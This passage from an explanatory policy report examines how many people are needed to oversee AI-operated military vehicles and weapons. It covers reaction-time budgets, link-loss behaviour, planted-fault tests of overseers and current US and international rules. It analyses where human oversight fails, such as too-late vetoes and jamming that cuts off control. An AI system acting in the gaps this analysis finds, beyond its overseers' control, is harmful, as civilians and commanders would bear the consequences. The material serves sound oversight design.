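| Lee and colleagues, 2009 | 2 people, 24 robots | Set routes and looked for victims | Experiment |
| DARPA swarm | 1 person, 100 robots | Managed a mixed swarm | Research study |

The Army's ratios come from exercises with weapons, while the highest ratio comes from a study of managing a swarm. A company that advertises one operator for 20 drones may have demonstrated 20 drones flying together in good conditions, with other people launching them and no enemy jamming the radio links. Its claim can be compared with a trial only if the company reports how many people were involved in total, what tasks the drones had to do, and how the operator coped when several drones needed help at once.

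### Ukrainian drone crews

In Ukraine, small attack drones that a pilot flies through a video headset commonly need a crew of several people. One flies the drone, another navigates or watches video from a reconnaissance drone, and others may prepare the explosives and launch the attack drone. A crew can use many drones in a day but often has only one attack drone in the air at a time. A reported number of drones per crew can therefore be the number used during a shift, not the number one person can supervise at once.

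Some drones can now steer themselves toward a target the pilot has selected, which helps when jamming cuts the video link in the last seconds of flight. Someone still has to find and choose the target. Developers in Ukraine also offer software that lets one person direct several drones. Their published ratios of drones to operators are company claims until a unit reports how many people it used and how often it hit the right targets.

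Ukrainian experience is also hard to apply to larger vehicles. A crew that loses a cheap drone can launch another, so it can accept sometimes responding to a drone too late. An army would be less willing to accept such delays with a robotic tank.

### A second seat for the fighter that leads the drones

The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, drones that will fly with crewed fighters and take orders from their crews. In 2023 it was planning for about 1,000 drones, assuming two for each of 500 fighters, a ratio that pilots had not demonstrated in combat. The F-35, one of the fighters in that plan, has a single seat.

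A fighter pilot has much less time to supervise drones than an operator on the ground. Suppose that flying, watching the sensors and using the radio take 50 per cent of the pilot's time, and that each drone takes 10 per cent. If performance falls once the pilot is busy more than 70 per cent of the time, the pilot can supervise two drones. A second crew member with no other duties could supervise seven.

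These invented figures understate the case for a second seat because the workload is uneven. An enemy who attacks the drones will probably attack the fighter too. If the pilot of a single-seat fighter has to spend a minute doing nothing but evading a missile, nobody on board is supervising the drones, which a second person could continue to do. China has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and many outside analysts expect the person in the back seat to direct drones.

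A second seat in the aircraft takes up space that could hold fuel and puts another person at risk. The drones' operator could sit in a different aircraft farther from the enemy, but would then depend on a longer radio link. Better automation might also remove the need for a second person to direct the drones' movements, since the drones can hold formation and avoid collisions without instructions. The second seat is easier to justify if the crew has to examine what the drones have found and decide what the drones may attack.

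### Moving vehicles and authorising weapons

One person can supervise more vehicles when they are moving than when they are fighting. Experiments with unmanned aircraft suggest that one operator can monitor up to about 15 with moderate automation, but can direct the missions and sensors of only about three. A vehicle that cannot work out its route can usually stop and wait. Deciding whether to fire takes more thought, and the operator may have only seconds to do it.

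Suppose each vehicle's sight marks a target at random, on average once every ten minutes, and the operator takes 20 seconds to examine each one. With ten vehicles, one mark arrives every minute on average, so the operator is busy only a third of the time, which looks manageable. If the vehicles wait for permission to fire, the only drawback is delay.

The result is very different if each vehicle fires after 30 seconds unless the operator stops it, the same limit as in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. The operator has to begin each check within ten seconds to finish in time. If the operator takes the targets in order and is never distracted or mistaken, the check still finishes too late to veto the shot for about 2 per cent of targets with one vehicle and about 21 per cent with ten, even though an operator with ten vehicles is idle for two-thirds of the time.

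## What should oversight of an AI-operated vehicle require?

An operator supervising ten vehicles can be idle most of the time and still be too late to stop a fifth of the vehicles' shots. A rule that set only a minimum ratio of supervisors to vehicles would not prevent this. The main military rules set no such ratio. They require human judgement or control and let armed forces decide who should exercise it and how quickly.

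### What the rules say about human judgement

The main US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the directive does not explain what "appropriate levels" means. A March 2026 briefing by the Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment does not mean manual control or a human in the loop. A commander can exercise it by assessing an area and deciding to send in a weapon that then operates by itself.

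The directive relies on other safeguards. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or request further input from an operator. The controls must show operators what the system is doing, what they have to do, and how to switch its functions on and off.

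An autonomous gun that protects a tank from incoming missiles is exempt from senior review if an operator supervises it and it fires only at equipment, not people. The same applies to a supervised weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so it does not address the risk of a robotic supply truck running someone over.

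President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so the 2023 provisions may not last. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action. The definition has no time limit, so read literally, it would include an overseer who always stops the vehicle one second after it hits somebody.

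US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, also quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both may be accurate, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a possible future. If AI does come to initiate actions, more overseers will be on the loop, where a late response has worse consequences than it does in the loop.

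British policy from 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither specifies how many people should oversee a system.

International law also governs the decision to attack, not how many people make it. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). These duties already apply to autonomous weapons. Countries have spent more than ten years discussing rules specific to these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

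A review conference of the convention ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to draw up an instrument within two years, but it set no staffing rule. Government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal.

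Under the European Union's AI Act, when a remote system identifies someone from their face or another physical feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities where two checks would be disproportionate, and it excludes systems used only for military purposes. Even so, it requires the second person for a particular decision rather than for the machine as a whole. Two separate checks are practical when police can wait for them, but a crew under missile attack cannot wait.

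### Staffing by function

An armed force could apply the same principle by listing what overseers have to do before deciding how many it needs.

| Function | What the overseer watches | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising movement | Route, obstacles, people nearby | Usually seconds |
| Authorising force | The target, its surroundings, friendly positions | Seconds to minutes |
| Watching the AI's health | Sensor faults, position errors, wrong or missed detections | Seconds to weeks |
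| Relieving or replacing an overseer | The current situation and the other overseers | Seconds in an emergency |

One person can often supervise the vehicle's movement and monitor the AI for faults, because many of the signs are the same. For example, a vehicle that drifts off its route may have a faulty position sensor. This works only while the vehicle drives well, because an overseer who has to steer it by hand will stop checking for other faults.

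Supervising movement and authorising force are harder to combine, because both are likely to need attention at the same moment, as in an ambush. Suppose a group of vehicles needs help with movement in 10 per cent of minutes and a decision about force in 5 per cent. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 0.5 per cent of minutes, or about seven minutes a day. If half of all decisions about force come with a movement problem, the overlap rises to 2.5 per cent, or 36 minutes a day, and much of it falls during fighting.

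Another reason that authorising force conflicts with monitoring the AI's health is that the person monitoring it must be willing to declare the target-finding software unreliable, even though this may interrupt an attack that the person at the weapon is trying to complete. A separate health overseer could have the authority to switch the gun from a mode where it fires unless stopped to one where it needs permission to fire. That would be safer than a power to disable the gun, because a mistaken warning would delay the vehicle's fire but leave it able to defend itself.

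A single crew may not notice some health problems in its vehicle. Suppose a sight starts wrongly marking 2 per cent of civilian trucks as military instead of 1 per cent. For a crew that sees 50 civilian trucks a day, false marks would rise from an average of one every two days to one a day, and the crew would probably not notice. A unit that combined the records of 20 such vehicles would see a rise from about 10 a day to 20. The directive already requires a system that can detect changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use to be in place before troops receive the weapon, but somebody has to read the results.

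The US Army is creating a job that could include this work. Mediafax reports that robotics technicians will go to the front to program and maintain the systems and keep them working when an enemy jams satellite navigation or communications. The company that built the AI could help find faults, but the June memorandum prohibits any company from having the ability to disable a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that finds a dangerous fault therefore has to warn the military, which needs someone ready to act on the warning.

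A reserve can do any other work that they can drop at once, such as planning the next route. The health overseer is a natural reserve for the movement overseer, if the military accepts that nobody will watch the AI's health for a few minutes. A reserve for the person authorising force needs the same authority and training as that person. A sleeping colleague can take the next shift but can't take over within ten seconds.

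In this scheme, four vehicles might need one person for movement, another for the use of force, and a third for the AI's health and emergencies. Covering those three posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes nine people. A fan-out of four vehicles per person would describe only the movement post, which takes three of the nine people.

### When more overseers cannot help

Suppose that a vehicle is driving itself at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) towards people its software has not recognised. A remote overseer takes four seconds to notice and six to understand and decide. The command takes one second to cross the radio link and the vehicle takes two to respond. The total is

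4 + 6 + 1 + 2 = 13 seconds,

and at full speed the vehicle covers 13 × 15 = 195 metres in that time. If the people come into view 100 metres ahead, the overseer is too late.

| Arrangement | Time | Distance covered | In time at 100 metres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 13 s | 195 m | No |
| Two overseers, who notice in half the time | 11 s | 165 m | No |
| Any number of overseers, who notice at once | 9 s | 135 m | No |
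| Two overseers who take 3 s to agree | 16 s | 240 m | No |
| One overseer, vehicle at half speed | 13 s | 97.5 m | Just |
| Automatic stop, with instant detection | 2 s | 30 m | Yes |

Extra overseers can shorten the time it takes to notice a danger, but they do little to shorten the other nine seconds. With these figures, one overseer is enough if the danger appears more than 195 metres ahead, and extra overseers may help if it appears between 135 and 195 metres ahead. Below 135 metres, they cannot help unless they also decide faster. The remaining choices are to slow the vehicle down, let it stop by itself, or keep it out of places where people can appear that close.

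The highest speed at which an overseer can still intervene is the distance at which a danger becomes visible divided by the total time. For 100 metres and 13 seconds, that is 7.7 metres a second, or about 28 km/h. This may be too fast for someone who has been doing other work. The slowest driver in the experiment on taking over an automated car needed about 26 seconds. Using that figure instead of the example's ten seconds of human time would raise the total to 29 seconds and lower the highest speed to about 12 km/h. An armed force should therefore base its speed limits on slow responses rather than average ones.

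Automatic stopping is fast, but it depends on the software detecting the danger and acting without delay, which did not happen in the Tempe crash. It works best if the vehicle stops for any solid object in its path without first identifying it. This also causes more needless stops, such as for bushes, which make the vehicle an easy target.

The same time budget applies to a gun that fires unless somebody stops it, though driving slowly does not help. If overseers would be too late even when they notice at once, the gun has to wait longer before firing, fire only with permission, or be allowed to fire by itself in fewer situations. Under the directive, operators of a supervised autonomous weapon must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and a time budget shows whether they can.

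Limits on where a gun points, or how long it stays armed, are easier to enforce than limits on what it may fire at, because they do not depend on the software identifying the target correctly. A rule that a gun may fire by itself only at incoming missiles fails if the software misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, as the Patriot that shot down the British Tornado did. A News reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, also wants limits on the weapons themselves, with a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people and restrictions on the rest.

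### What a vehicle should do when the link fails

If the link fails completely, the overseer cannot intervene. The vehicle then has to follow preset instructions, and each of the main options for these has a serious drawback.

| Behaviour | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Unlikely to run into anyone | An enemy can destroy or capture the vehicle, and it may block a road |
| Return | May save the vehicle and restore contact | It may meet friendly troops or civilians on the way, and an enemy can follow it |
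| Continue | The mission goes on | Nobody can correct an error or pass on new orders |

An enemy will exploit any predictable response to lost communications. If vehicles always stop, one cheap jammer could halt a whole platoon in front of enemy guns. If they always continue, jamming cuts off the human who might have stopped them from attacking the wrong people. The Congressional Research Service describes the ability to fight with poor or no communications as one of the main expected advantages of autonomous weapons. Armies therefore have a strong reason to prefer vehicles that continue.

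The best response depends on where the vehicle is. In a town, stopping usually puts the fewest civilians at risk. On an exposed hillside with nobody nearby, moving to cover may be better. Commanders can set a different response for each part of a route, but the vehicle then has to determine its position, and jamming may affect satellite navigation as well as the radio.

Movement and firing need separate instructions, so that a vehicle can be allowed to drive back to its own lines without being allowed to attack anything on the way. The 2012 edition of the US directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing new targets when it loses communications. The 2023 edition omits this explicit ban but still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. A weapon approved as fully autonomous may choose its own targets with or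 without a link, but it must end the attack if it reaches the limits of its orders and cannot request further input.

Permission that an operator gave before the link failed should also expire. A truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 300 metres in 30 seconds, and may have left an empty road for a crowded street by the time the missile arrives.

Many losses of contact are brief, so an immediate stop may be unnecessary. Suppose a vehicle loses contact 20 times a day and 90 per cent of the breaks last less than ten seconds. If it stops firing at once but keeps driving at 5 metres a second for up to ten seconds before stopping, it will stop about twice a day instead of 20 times. But it can travel up to 50 metres with nobody watching during each break. That is reasonable only if its sensors show at least 50 metres of clear ground, plus room to brake.

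Restoring the link can overload an overseer. If jamming stops and five vehicles reconnect at once, someone needs to check where each one is and what it has done. Each vehicle should stay still, or keep to a safe routine, until an overseer has reviewed it.

### Testing overseers with planted faults

A time budget assumes that somebody notices the problem. An armed force can find out how often this happens by secretly introducing faults and counting how many the overseers catch. A fair test would include these steps:

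1. Choose varied faults, such as a frozen camera picture, a wrong map position, a missed target and a civilian truck marked as hostile.
2. Introduce them at unpredictable times during long runs that are otherwise uneventful, with the gun simulated or disconnected.
3. Count a detection only if the overseer's command would have taken effect in time.
4. Record how often overseers stop a vehicle that is working properly, because a crew that stops everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
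5. Use different crews, including tired ones.

If a crew catches all 29 faults in 29 independent trials, the result supports a miss rate below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a crew that missed 10 per cent of faults would have only about a 4.7 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 29) of catching them all. Showing that the miss rate is below a lower limit would take many more trials. The same calculation applies to automatic takeovers in aircraft.

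| Miss rate to rule out | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

A good crew can easily fail the shortest test, because a crew that misses 5 per cent of faults has only about a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29. Longer tests that allow a miss or two are fairer, but the testers have to fix the number of trials beforehand, because the calculation no longer holds if they keep going until the result looks good.

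The limit on the share of dangerous errors that overseers may miss should depend on how often each vehicle makes them and how many vehicles there are. Suppose 50 vehicles each run for 10 hours a day and make one dangerous error per 100 hours. Together they would make five a day. Overseers who miss 10 per cent of these would let one through every two days on average, compared with one every 20 days if they miss 1 per cent.

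Independence between trials is the hardest condition to meet. Catching the same frozen camera 29 times shows little about whether a crew would catch other faults. A crew that has just seen five faults in an hour is also watching for a sixth, so faults have to be rare, which makes the test long. At one fault every four hours, 29 trials take 116 hours and 299 trials take 1,196 hours, or about 150 eight-hour shifts. Several crews can share the trials, but the result then applies to crews in general and could hide a weak one.

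Comparing one overseer with two takes longer still. If a lone overseer misses 10 per cent of faults and a pair misses 5 per cent, researchers would need more than 400 trials of each arrangement for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trials would be expensive, but researchers could use them to measure how many more faults a pair catches, which they cannot do from accident reports. A large software update could also outdate the results, since it may change which errors the vehicle makes and how much the crew trusts it.

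### Who runs the tests?

The organisation that builds or buys a vehicle has an interest in its passing tests. In the United States, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation provides an independent check. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that the law requires this office to approve the operational test plans of major weapon programmes. Directive 3000.09 gives the office further duties for autonomous weapons, such as setting standards for realistic tests and for collecting data after troops receive the weapons.

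The office now has fewer people to do this, because in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to cut staff and drop work that the law does not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in areas they knew little about, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. These findings cover weapons in general, but planted-fault tests would be easy to cut because they take many hours and need people who understand both software and human behaviour.

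There is a good case for faster testing. According to GAO's earlier report, major programmes took about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, and software can become obsolete long before then. GAO recommended involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Planted faults suit this approach because testers can start with a simulator and change a confusing display before anyone builds the vehicle. In November 2025, however, the Secretary ordered less test oversight as well as more modern test facilities.

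ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons. To save time, the memo bars one service from repeating another's safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders must also weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon. If the Pentagon extends this approach to armed vehicles, it should treat a smaller crew as a material change, because a test with three overseers does not show that one can do the job.

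New military commands could strengthen or weaken oversight. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission stresses building affordable uncrewed systems quickly and at scale. The Army is also setting up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, with autonomous combat vehicles due by the 2028 fiscal year.

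A Senate proposal would create a similar robotics command, with its own budget and authority to run operational tests but less power to buy equipment. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the House had not adopted it. Testers inside such a command would know the technology well and could start early. But they would report to a commander whose success depends on getting the vehicles into service, so an outside office would still need to approve the test plans and see the raw results. Senators Coons and Reed introduced a separate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons.

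The commands could also decide who the overseers are. The Pentagon's plan includes new career fields for robotics, with instructions to the services due by 4 December 2026. If those fields cover only people who build, fly and repair the machines, checking that the AI is working properly and standing ready to relieve an overseer may remain extra duties for people who are already busy. Separate qualifications for supervising movement, authorising force and monitoring the AI would let testers assess each job and let commanders see which jobs nobody is doing.
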